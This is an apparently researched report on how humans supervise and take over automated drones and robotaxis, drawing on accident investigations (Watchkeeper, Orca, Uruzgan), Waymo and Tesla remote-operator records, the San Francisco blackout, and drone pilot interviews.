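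Two of the Army's Shadow drones had accidents on one mission, and a command that nobody had cancelled caused the second. The automatic landing system failed, which damaged the first drone. Its crew then sent a command to stop the engine, but the drone's broken antenna could not receive it. The same control station then took over a second Shadow that was coming in to land. The software was still waiting for an acknowledgement, so it sent the command to the second drone and stopped its engine. The crew had skipped checklist items, but the display also gave them no clear sign that the command was still active.

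Williams found that in most of these cases the crew taking over did not know how the system was set. One proposed remedy is to link the two control stations so that the new one must match the old one's settings before it takes control. This would have prevented the Nogales crash and perhaps the Hunter training accident. It would not have helped the internal pilot whose autopilot was not working, because that fault was on the aircraft. In the Shadow case, copying every setting could have transferred the waiting command to another station. Those two crews needed a display of what the aircraft could do and what it was about to do.

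Some errors of execution come from the pilot's position rather than from a handover of control. When a drone flies towards an external pilot, left and right on the joystick are reversed from the pilot's point of view. Williams considers this reversal the most likely reason that external pilots have trouble with control. Landing accounted for 47% of the Hunter accidents that involved human factors.

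### Automation that did what its designers had programmed

Automating the landing removes the joystick problem but can produce automation surprises. In November 2000, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone was hovering at 500 feet when its crew commanded it to land. Ground handling had damaged its antennas, so its radar altimeter read two feet. After the drone descended two feet, the altimeter indicated that it was on the ground, and the drone shut down its engine.

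A Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that can fly whole missions automatically, ran off a runway because its planning software applied a rule meant for flight to taxiing. The software set a speed of 155 knots wherever two consecutive points on the route differed enough in height, and the programmers had not expected such a difference between two points on the ground. After the drone landed at an alternate airport, the crew commanded it to taxi. It accelerated until it was moving too fast to make a turn, and its nose gear collapsed.

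Better displays would have helped the Global Hawk's crew more than the Fire Scout's. The Global Hawk's crew would surely have questioned the planned taxi speed if they had seen it before sending the command. The Fire Scout's crew would have needed a second measurement of height and the ability to stop the shutdown immediately.

Helios, an experimental aircraft for very long flights, broke up in turbulence in June 2003. Its pilot could give instructions to the autopilot but could not directly control the aircraft's attitude, and had no display to show an approaching loss of control. About ten minutes before the breakup, the pilot was also becoming overloaded, partly by preparations for a handover. Williams lists the accident under both transfer and automation, but it is hard to tell how much the handover mattered, because the pilot lacked the controls to save the aircraft anyway.

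### What happened and what should have happened

On 13 June 2018, a British military Watchkeeper drone was landing automatically in a crosswind at West Wales Airport. It touched the runway, but its landing system did not sense the ground, so it abandoned the landing and began to climb for another attempt. The crew saw grass on their video and thought the drone had landed beside the runway. They stopped the engine at 40 feet, and the drone glided across a road into a tree.

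Researchers at the University of Southampton and the company Thales re-analysed the official accident report. Lynch, Banks and colleagues, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, used a model by the psychologist Ulric Neisser, in which what people perceive triggers expectations from past experience. These expectations guide their actions, and the results change what they perceive next. With the help of four specialists, they drew one version of the landing as it happened and another as it should have happened:

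| Stage | What happened | What should have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown | A controller reports that the drone is down, and the crew believe it has landed | The crew wait for the display to confirm "ground contact" and then "free roll" |
| Drift to the right | The crew watch the video, which shows grass | They watch the display, which shows an automatic abort and a climb |
| The next few seconds | The pilot orders an abort, then stops the engine | The pilot leaves the engine running, and the drone tries again |

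The emergency lasted six seconds. The drone started an abort by itself, and the pilot ordered one four seconds later, so the command had no effect. Two seconds after that, the pilot stopped the engine, which would have been the right input if the drone really had been on the grass. Stopping the engine was a mode error, and so an error of execution.

The crew had good reasons for their belief. Drones had drifted off the centreline at this airport before. The camera faced backwards during landing to protect its lens, so it gave only a partial view, and one pilot at first said the drift was to the left when it was to the right. The crew knew from earlier trials that a Watchkeeper slows down much faster on grass than on a runway, so they thought they had to stop the engine quickly. The alert that could have corrected their belief was visually faint and, it seems, silent.

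Having five people in the control station, including an instructor and a spare pilot, did not help. The spare pilot called out "engine cut" just after the pilot had announced it. This weakens the case for the backup pilot that the NTSB wanted after Nogales, at least when the backup sees the same misleading information. A colleague assigned only to watch the display might have done better.

Lynch and colleagues suggest a larger alert with a sound, more training for unexpected situations, and perhaps turning off the video during landing. Turning off the video could remove a distraction, but the crew also used it to check that the runway was clear. Thales had supplied the drones, and five of the 54 had crashed, according to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019). Three of the five researchers had posts at Thales, which is a reason for some caution,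 although they criticize the display more than the pilots.

### A crew spread over several sites

On 25 March 2025, a Phoenix Wings Orca, an electric delivery drone weighing 39 kilograms, was flying between a farm and a field beside Coventry Hospital in England. Unlike the Watchkeeper crew, who sat in one room, the Orca's crew were in four places and coordinated by radio. The remote pilot was at a computer some miles away, a safety pilot with a hand controller stood at the hospital, another crew member managed the take-offs at the farm, and an observer was about midway between the farm and the hospital.

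According to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025), each pilot had a switch that armed or disarmed the drone, turning the power to its motors on or off. The pilots had to talk to each other to keep the two switches in the same position, disarming after every landing and arming before every take-off. They did this even when the drone was out of range of the safety pilot's controller and the safety pilot's switch had no effect.

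On the sixth flight, the drone took off from the farm and came within range of the hospital 52 seconds later. The safety pilot's switch was set to "disarm", so the motors stopped and the drone crashed in a wooded area of a public park. The AAIB thinks the two pilots had probably disarmed together after the previous landing, and that the safety pilot's switch was still on "disarm" when the drone was armed for take-off. Leaving that switch on "arm" all afternoon, against the procedure, would have prevented the crash. The pilots' checklist did not require one of them to read out the setting and the other to confirm it.

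Nobody intended this handover. The safety pilot gained the power to stop the motors because the drone flew close enough, and neither pilot had to request or accept the change. Communication was partly the cause, but a single missed radio call should not have brought the drone down.

The manufacturer had foreseen this situation and designed the software to ignore a disarm signal unless it had first received an arm signal from the same controller. In November 2024, the manufacturer added a filter to remove brief glitches in the signal, and the filter defeated this protection. Nobody had tested the new version with a drone in flight receiving a signal from a disarmed controller.

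The operator had not realised that disarming also disabled the emergency parachute. Even if enabled, the parachute might not have worked perfectly, because the drone was cruising at 60 metres, the manufacturer's minimum height for full effect, and the parachute would have opened automatically only once the drone was already falling fast.

The manufacturer has corrected the software, and the operator has added a check that the switches match. They disagree about whether the safety pilot is useful. The manufacturer points out that no other operator of the Orca uses one and that a second controller adds complexity. But a safety pilot can see problems that a distant colleague cannot, so it may be better to keep the safety pilot and make it impossible to disarm the drone in flight. The manufacturer was considering that change.

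### Video, chat and radio over Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12. A Predator crew in Nevada had been watching the vehicles and describing them to a US ground commander, who believed they were carrying insurgents. The case is evidence about information overload and communication, but not about how well people take over an aircraft, because nobody handed over flight control.

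*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a Geographical Imaginations essay that draws on testimony to the investigation, describes a different kind of transfer, in which a gunship watching the convoy ran low on fuel at about 5:30 a.m. and left the task to the Predator.

*In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) reports that Air Force and Army officials blamed overload. The crew had to follow the drone's video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges with analysts and troops. They did not give enough attention to solid reports that there were children in the group. A senior officer briefed on the inquiry, who did not want to be named, thought the deaths would not have happened "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately."

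HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, a book extract, explains that some analysts watched the video while others typed conclusions from it. Screeners then sent the conclusions by chat to a coordinator in Nevada. A remark about a child could pass through three people before it reached the pilot.

The military investigators were less sympathetic to the crew. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), they found that the crew reported inaccurately and "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy might not be an attacking force. They also blamed command posts in Afghanistan for failing to analyse the situation properly or to tell the ground commander that the vehicles were not a threat. Six officers received reprimands or admonishments.

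The investigators found that the crew discounted evidence against an attack. Overload alone does not explain such one-sided errors, because a crew that simply had too much to read should have missed signs of weapons as often as signs of children. The errors look more like the result of expectation, or of the strong pressure to protect the troops nearby. There was also time to question the first impression, since the ground commander let the situation develop for several hours.

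Even so, both explanations may be partly right. People with too much information have to choose what to pay attention to, and a crew that expects an attack will probably focus on messages that fit that expectation. The institutions also had reasons to prefer one account or the other. An Army general led the investigation that criticised an Air Force crew, while the US Air Force (2010) emphasised that the report found problems in both ground and air units. Fewer chat windows might have helped, but the crew would still have needed someone whose job was to argue that the people in the vehicles were civilians.

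### Hindsight and missing successes

Accidents are good evidence that a failure can happen. One crash is enough to prove that a lever with two functions can stop an engine, and a designer should change the lever without waiting for another crash. But a manager deciding how many backup pilots to hire needs to know how often handovers fail, and accident reports seldom include the number that succeeded.

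The Nogales drone's record allows a rough estimate of the risk of routine handovers. It had flown 1,217 hours on 118 flights, and its pilots changed places about every two hours, so it had gone through nearly 500 changes of pilot without being destroyed. The risk of emergency switches between consoles is harder to estimate. There had been about 16 lockups, but the log does not show how many occurred in flight or how many led to a switch. The one crash might therefore mean that one in 16 emergency switches (6%) ended badly, or it might have followed the first one ever attempted.

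Hobbs, Cardoza and Null (2021), in *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, describe a general lack of data on incidents with these aircraft, and have tried to fill the gap by collecting pilots' own accounts, including of events that ended safely. Official investigators occasionally examine such events too. In December 2020, both engines of a Tekever AR5 drone stopped as it prepared to land at Lydd in southern England. An external pilot saw the nose drop more than usual, realised that the engines were silent, tested the throttles and took control, and the drone landed safely (AAIB, 2021). This pilot could see and hear the aircraft, whereas the pilot near Nogales had a blank display and an alarm that didn't identify the problem. One safe landing doesn't prove that hearing the aircraft made the difference, but it fits the argument about missing senses.

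Secrecy and missing recordings also limit the evidence. Nobody recorded the conversations in the Nogales control station, so the NTSB relied on the pilot's and technician's memories, which differ on who decided to cut the link. Customs kept the details of its flight authorisation secret. The Ministry of Defence (2019) withheld some technical information from the published Watchkeeper report to protect a contractor's commercial interests, and parts of the public version of the Uruzgan investigation are blacked out.

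Hindsight distorts how investigators interpret the remaining evidence. An investigator who knows that the engine stopped can pick the one warning that mattered out of a crowded display, and the lever's position then looks obvious. The instructor who quickly noticed the lever's position had just heard what had happened and was not trying to fly the drone. The ideal version of the Watchkeeper landing has the same weakness, because the researchers drew it knowing that the display was right and the video was misleading. In a different landing, the display might have frozen and shown the wrong information while the video was accurate.

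Judging people by the rules and knowledge that existed before an accident helps to avoid hindsight bias. The checklist required the pilot near Nogales to match the levers, and the Altair's engine had already stopped after a similar switch, so both the pilot's omission and the unchanged lever can be faulted without hindsight. The Watchkeeper crew is much harder to fault, because the picture they believed for six seconds did show grass.

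## Incident reports and fleet records from robotaxis

Few investigators have examined a robotaxi handover as closely as the NTSB examined the console switch near Nogales. The public record consists mostly of letters from companies to a US senator, filings with a California regulator, crash reports that manufacturers write about their own cars, and one city's emergency call logs. Most of the figures come from companies that have a commercial interest in making the numbers look good. But the record does cover an evening when much of a fleet needed help at the same time, a situation the drone accidents could not show.

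### Advice and remote driving

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote operators to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All except Tesla replied that their remote staff advise the vehicle but do not drive it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. May Mobility's agents suggest or approve manoeuvres, and an agent at Motional might suggest two lane changes in a row to get past a congested pick-up area. Because the software decides whether and when to act on a suggestion, all of this counts as remote assistance in Shi and colleagues' scheme.

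Waymo's letter has the most detail. A car contacts an agent when it meets something ambiguous, and the exchange typically lasts seconds. The agent then returns to a pool to wait for a request from any other car. Nobody watches a particular car between requests. The tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and agents need a separate certificate for each type of request. Half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. A more experienced team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

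Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. This ratio isn't a fan-out in Olsen and Goodrich's sense, because some of the cars are parked or charging and no agent is responsible for any particular one. Mileage is more informative. Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles and complete more than 400,000 paid trips a week, so if the work were spread evenly, each agent would cover about 340 miles and 34 trips an hour. People in the older experiments often struggled with four vehicles, but many of them had to keep track of every vehicle all the time.

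Tesla's letter describes operators in Austin and Palo Alto who also wait for requests. They can give advice, change the car's path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, or reboot its systems. If none of that works, they can drive it. An operator can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the software limits the speed to 10 mph. Tesla calls this a last resort that saves waiting for somebody to come and move the car.

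Waymo also has something close to remote driving. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can move it forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used this tool outside training.

The letters also show that working conditions differ widely. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, by day or night. May Mobility's agents work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. If Bainbridge is right about how quickly vigilance fades, May Mobility's schedule is safer for anyone watching a quiet screen, but neither company has published error rates that would test this.

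According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo considers the number a trade secret and argues that a raw count would mislead, because its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers.

Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share has since fallen to about 6%. The agents' work has changed a lot, but these figures don't show whether there is less of it, because the share could have fallen if requests about obstacles became rarer or if other requests became more common. If the obstacles were the easy cases, the remaining work is probably harder.

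### Latency

Delay matters much more when a remote operator is driving a car than when the operator is answering a yes-or-no question from a car that has stopped to wait. At 10 mph a car covers about 4.5 metres a second, so if its video arrives 300 milliseconds late, the car is already 1.3 metres further on than it looks. It then keeps moving while the command to brake travels back.

Markey's office collected these one-way figures, in milliseconds. A dash means that it reports no figure.

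| Company | Typical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey sees serious risks in this spread and cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. Its criticism of Waymo's agents in the Philippines is weaker on latency than it sounds, because the extra distance adds about a fifth of a second to a round trip, while a request and its answer take several seconds. Most of that time is presumably spent waiting for a free agent and then for the agent to think. Tesla has the most reason to worry about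 latency, since its operators may drive, but it gave no figure.

Delayed video could still mislead an assistant if something in the scene is moving. The companies reply that the car checks each suggestion against its own sensors before acting on it. Waymo points to a video in which a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. This check protects against advice that conflicts with something the car can detect, but advice can be wrong in other ways.

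### A wrong answer in Austin

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, so the law required other drivers to stop. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus.

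An empty Waymo approaching the school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed while it waited for a reply. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

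In Austin, the robotaxi correctly stopped and sent a sensible query to a remote operator, but then acted on the operator's wrong answer. Most theory about handovers concerns a different case, in which the machine fails and a person is too slow or too confused to take over.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. His office thinks this incident casts doubt on that claim, and it does, though it may not refute what the engineers meant. Their examples concern objects in the car's path, but the road past a school bus can be clear and still be dangerous because a child may be about to step into it. The car requested help with the signals because its software was unsure of them, so it had little basis for overruling the agent.

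The NTSB has not explained why the agent got it wrong. Markey's office wonders whether a slow connection showed the agent an outdated picture, but it has no evidence for this, and the sequence of events makes it unlikely. The bus was apparently already signalling when the Waymo stopped, and four cars passed before the agent replied. A delay would have had to last many seconds to hide the bus's signals, and Waymo puts the typical delay for its American centres at 150 milliseconds.

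A poor view is a more plausible explanation. The first three cars passed between the Waymo and the bus, and others doing the same could have hidden the stop arms while the agent was looking. Flashing lights can also be hard to make out in compressed video. Alternatively, the agent may have seen everything and misread it, since a stream of drivers passing a bus suggests that nobody has to stop. In that case, the agent would have failed to build situation awareness rather than lost it.

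The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are on, and "No" could answer either. The NTSB's account doesn't mention whether the agent had an "I can't tell" option.

Austin's school district has reported other Waymos passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles to correct the problem. The NTSB describes remote assistance only in the January case, so it is unclear whether agents were involved in the others.

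### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's remote operators have driven its robotaxis into objects. Manufacturers must report crashes of automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Tesla kept its descriptions of these crashes secret until May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*.

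In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.

The second crash happened in Austin in January 2026. According to Tesla's description in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), a copy of the federal record, the safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator took over while the car was stationary and drove straight ahead. The car was moving at about 9 mph when its front left side scraped a temporary barricade at a construction site.

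The third was in Houston in May. An empty car had stopped on a dead-end road, and while an operator was getting it out, it went onto a grassy slope. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026) records that it then touched "a hidden tree stump" at 2 mph.

By late November, a remote person had been driving in five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blogger's critical analysis of the federal data. That was about one in nine of the 43 robotaxi crashes Tesla had reported since July 2025. In at least four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took over. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. This is expected, because their remote staff advise the cars but do not drive them, and it does not show how often bad advice contributed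 to a crash.

Successful remote interventions don't produce crash reports, so every intervention that appears in one ended in a collision, as Electrek remarks. The failure rate depends on how many times Tesla's operators have driven remotely, which Tesla has not published. Five crashes would be a failure rate of 10% if they had driven 50 times, but 0.1% if they had driven 5,000 times.

The federal data are also unreliable about who was driving. In the January record, the field for operator type reads "None", although Tesla wrote in its description that a remote operator had control. Tesla first filled in the field correctly in its Houston report. All five reports list the automated system as engaged, so a researcher who relied on the fields and skipped the descriptions would have missed the first two crashes. NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* warns users that the reports may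 be incomplete or unverified.

The three operators whose crashes are described above connected to cars that needed help, so none of them had lost track of the situation after hours of watching. How much latency contributed depends on speed. If the delay were 0.3 seconds, a figure assumed for illustration, a car at 9 mph would be 1.2 metres ahead of where the video showed it, which could easily turn a tight squeeze past a barricade into a scrape. At 2 mph the gap would be 27 centimetres, so latency explains much less about the Houston crash. The more likely cause there is the operator's view. Grass may have hidden the stump from every camera. Perhaps a driver in the seat would have hit it too, though someone in the car could have got out to look.

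The fence crash is harder to explain. The operator who accelerated over the kerb may have misjudged the steering angle or pressed too hard on a control that gives no sense of the car's movement, but Tesla's description doesn't give a reason. In the first two crashes, someone on board with a direct view of the road had asked for help from a remote operator who could see less. It would be useful to know whether the two were talking to each other when the car crashed.

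The 10 mph limit did not prevent any of these crashes, but it must have made them less severe. The Houston crash and the barricade crash caused only property damage.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But many also stood still at junctions, waiting for a person to confirm that they could go.

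Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and they made sense at the time. A signal that looks dark might be a working red light that the cameras missed, and driving through it could kill someone. On an ordinary day few signals are out, so checking each one is very little work for an agent.

In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explains that its cars do not request help at every dark traffic signal, but that when they do, they wait until an agent replies. Its letter to Markey, by contrast, describes agents as offering context that a car can often do without.

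The check was a case of clumsy automation, because it flooded the agents with questions on an evening when the streets were already in chaos. The requests were correlated, so a sudden backlog is what the queue model predicts. The filing and the city's records give this sequence:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some signals are dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
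| 2:20 | Firefighters arrive at the failed substation, find a Waymo in the way and have to move it |
| About 3:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and replies slow down |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports of problem vehicles than at any other time |

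Once replies slowed down, the delays probably caused further delays. A car waiting in a junction holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other Waymo cars. Waymo lists congestion and stationary vehicles among the reasons its cars stopped that day.

It is still odd that the agents could not keep up. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation, and each had taken an agent 30 seconds (an invented and probably generous figure), 70 agents could have finished the 58 hours of work in 50 minutes. Either the cars sent many more requests than they made crossings, or the requests took much longer than usual, or only some of the agents had the right certificate and the time to answer. Waymo may also have had fewer agents in December than the 70 it reported in February. It has not explained which of these was the bottleneck.

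A Waymo manager told the city's supervisors in March that the company analyses demand in detail and can add agents to match. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that he also said the agents' location had no bearing on what happened. He may well be right about the location, since latency would not leave a car standing for minutes. The agents may also have answered every question correctly once they got to it.

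### Counting the stops

Waymo's lawyer told a hearing on 9 January that the number of stalled cars and the timeline were confidential, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company published a count three weeks later.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the regulator defines as periods of at least two minutes when a car cannot proceed without outside help. KQED and the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both mistook the number of stoppages for the number of cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area.

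The count is a rough measure of how badly remote assistance coped. It includes stops in heavy traffic and behind other stationary vehicles, and Waymo notes that without reviewing each case by hand, nobody can be certain that the car needed help. It also leaves out shorter stops, so a car that blocked a junction for 110 seconds would not be counted.

Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This shows that the cars were in working order, but the 96% could include waits of 40 minutes as well as waits of two. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so together they lasted at least 53 hours. Waymo has not released the actual durations, and it declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

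A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 of the remaining cars and that first responders moved the other two. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic. The city's records mention at least four cases in which first responders moved a car, so either the city and Waymo count differently or Waymo doesn't know about all of them.

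### An ambulance and a telephone queue

The SFMTA gave San Francisco's account in February in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, the fire service and the emergency department. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

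Cars were waiting for agents while dispatchers were waiting for someone to pick up the phone. The wait on the phone made the wait for agents more dangerous, because the dispatchers knew which of the stopped cars mattered most. An agent who is asked to confirm a dark traffic light can't tell from the request that there is an ambulance behind the car.

One ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 to ask for the car to be moved, and called again at 5:55 to ask when Waymo's field team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late. At about the same time, a Waymo fully blocked a street that a fire crew needed to reach a burning building. At 5:32, the city had messaged the robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Another crew had reached the fire within four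 minutes of setting out, so the blocked crew was reinforcement.

Waymo's explanation for the evening does not account for the car at the substation, which firefighters found in their way at about 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests. The hotline had also failed before, on an afternoon in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message. Better handling of dark signals would not have fixed either problem.

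The SFMTA cautions that city staff keep its records to run emergency services and buses, not to measure the effects of robotaxis. During the blackout, emergency operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the large majority had nothing to do with automated cars. It is often impossible to tell how much of a delay was due to a stopped Waymo and how much to the dark streets around it. The city also cannot document exactly how long its dispatchers spent on hold.

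With those reservations, the agency found 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency believes the real numbers were much higher, because its staff were too busy to write reports. But the count may also be biased upward, because most of the incidents came from calls by the public, and people are probably quicker to report an empty robotaxi in a junction than a broken-down van. The city also wants regulators to make the companies share data and plan for disasters, which gives it a reason to stress the harm.

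### Waymo's changes

Waymo can now mark a region as being without power, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. It also has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Company representatives told the supervisors about extra training for hotline staff, a system for handling the most important problems first, and more capacity for large incidents, but gave no staffing numbers.

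Marking the region seems the most effective of these, because it prevents the requests and doesn't require extra agents who would be idle on ordinary days. But cars will now make more decisions without a human check at junctions where drivers are confused and police officers may be directing traffic. Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how often agents used to tell a car to wait, a figure Waymo hasn't published. If agents approved nearly every request, the check mostly caused delay, but if they stopped one car in 50, removing it will make the cars less safe.

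The alert should help because Waymo was slow to react, suspending its service 55 minutes after the surge began. Cars heading to a depot after that still had to cross dark junctions, which may partly explain why complaints peaked after the suspension. Zoox told Markey that it monitors its remote staff's workload in real time and makes fewer robotaxis available if they have too much to do. In a blackout this would strand some passengers, but it would stop new trips from adding to the queue.

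Waymo's remedy is specific to power cuts. San Francisco's officials worry more about an earthquake, which could damage roads, start fires and bring down the phone network at once. If the cars could not reach an agent, they would all have to find somewhere safe to stop.

### Requests, response times and correct answers

Waymo's published figures don't show how busy its remote agents are. An agent who covers 340 miles of driving an hour and takes 20 seconds per request (an invented figure) would be busy about half the time if cars asked for help every four miles, but only 1% of the time if they asked every 200 miles. A company should worry about fatigue and approvals given out of habit in the first case, and about boredom and lack of practice in the second. Without the rate of requests, an outsider can't tell which theory of handovers applies to Waymo's agents, or whether the cars are becoming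 more independent.

The company says it answers requests within seconds on average. That average can hide a few very long waits, which are the ones that matter when an ambulance needs to get through. It would be much more useful to know how long the slowest 1% of responses took on a normal day and on 20 December, and how long callers to the hotline waited.

The most valuable missing record is how often agents are right. Waymo evidently keeps one, since it wrote in its letter that it measures agents by correctness and handling time. Publishing it would show whether errors like the one about the school bus in Austin occur, say, once in 10,000 answers or once in 20. The record would also need to include how many wrong answers the software rejected, because the companies' case for remote assistance depends heavily on that safeguard.

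Comparing agents' reply times with their error rates would also be useful. An agent under pressure to keep handling times short may answer before getting a clear view, but Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, which gives agents a reason to take more time. If the fastest replies were wrong more often, Waymo would have a good reason to let its agents take longer, at least when the car has already stopped somewhere safe.

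## Interviews with operators of uncrewed aircraft and ships

Researchers at the University of Southampton have interviewed people who fly drones and operate uncrewed ships, mostly about flights and voyages that ended safely. Their questions were similar to those of accident investigators, who ask what operators could see at the time and why a wrong answer seemed right to them, but usually only after something has gone badly wrong. Even a complete record of operators' right and wrong answers would not include this information.

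### Eighteen interventions

For *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones. Five were serving in the Royal Air Force and four worked for companies. The nine had flown such drones for an average of 527 hours, and most had also flown crewed aircraft.

Each pilot described one event during highly automated flight in which they had decided to step in, and another in which the system had reported a problem or begun the intervention itself.

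| Who began the intervention | Event | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Avoiding bad weather | 3 |
| Pilot | Dealing with a failure that the system had not yet reported | 3 |
| Pilot | Correcting a wrong input | 2 |
| Pilot | Avoiding other air traffic | 1 |
| System | Air-data sensor failure | 4 |
| System | Battery sensor failure | 1 |
| System | Failure of the unit that measures the aircraft's motion | 1 |
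| System | Generator failure | 1 |
| System | Engine failure | 1 |
| System | Loss of the communications link | 1 |

Six of the nine events that the system started were sensor failures. Air-data sensors measure air pressure around the aircraft, and its computers use this to work out speed and height. When one of these sensors fails, the screen may show a false speed and the autopilot may act on it.

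Three pilots noticed a failure before the system reported it. Pilots said they often detected a change when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as descending when it should have been flying level. This fits Endsley's theory of passive processing, because pilots can be surprised by the aircraft only if they have predicted what it will do.

The interview method is based on Neisser's model of perception, which Lynch's group had used to re-analyse the Watchkeeper crash. For each event, the interviewer asks what the pilot already knew or expected, what the pilot did, and what information was available, including from the displays, the weather and messages from colleagues. In *Trustworthy UAV relationships* (2022), Parnell, Fischer and colleagues had added questions about trust and tried them on six drone operators.

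A researcher then sorted the pilots' remarks into categories. There were 1,032 about the world, 679 about actions and 277 about prior knowledge. Prior knowledge may have mattered more than its count suggests, because people use much of what they know without noticing and find it hard to describe.

The most common categories were display indications (215 remarks), the status of the aircraft (197), technological conditions, meaning how well the equipment and its data were working (131), and monitoring the system (107). The exact order deserves little weight. A second researcher independently sorted about 10% of the remarks, and the agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was a moderate 0.51:

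κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.51 means that the two people who sorted the remarks chose the same category for about 56% of them, assuming for illustration that they would have agreed on 10% by chance. The difference between 215 and 197 could easily come from how one person sorted the remarks. The top two categories also overlap, because pilots learn the aircraft's status from the display. The interviewer asked about displays, so the totals partly reflect the questions.

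### Full screens and missing information

The pilots' complaints are more informative than the totals. One was about stale data. A reading that has stopped updating looks the same as a steady one, so a pilot may keep trusting it, and some systems did little to show the difference.

Pilots also complained that displays showed current values but not trends. The system warned the pilot only when a value crossed a limit, even if it had been drifting towards that limit for 20 minutes. To catch the drift earlier, the pilot had to remember the previous readings and, on some systems, the limits as well. At least one pilot had a display that plotted readings over time, so designers already know how to solve this problem.

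Pilots also missed being able to hear the aircraft. Those who had worked as external pilots, or had flown crewed aircraft, described listening to the engine, the gearbox and the wind over the wings. Grindley and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Anthony Tvaryanas in which drone pilots checked their engine instruments less when they had only visual cues. Without sound, pilots may therefore lose both a sign of trouble and a reminder to look for it.

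Unclear modes caused the most basic uncertainty. Asked whether the aircraft had seemed trustworthy at the time, one pilot answered, "I'd say no, because I don't know what it's doing".

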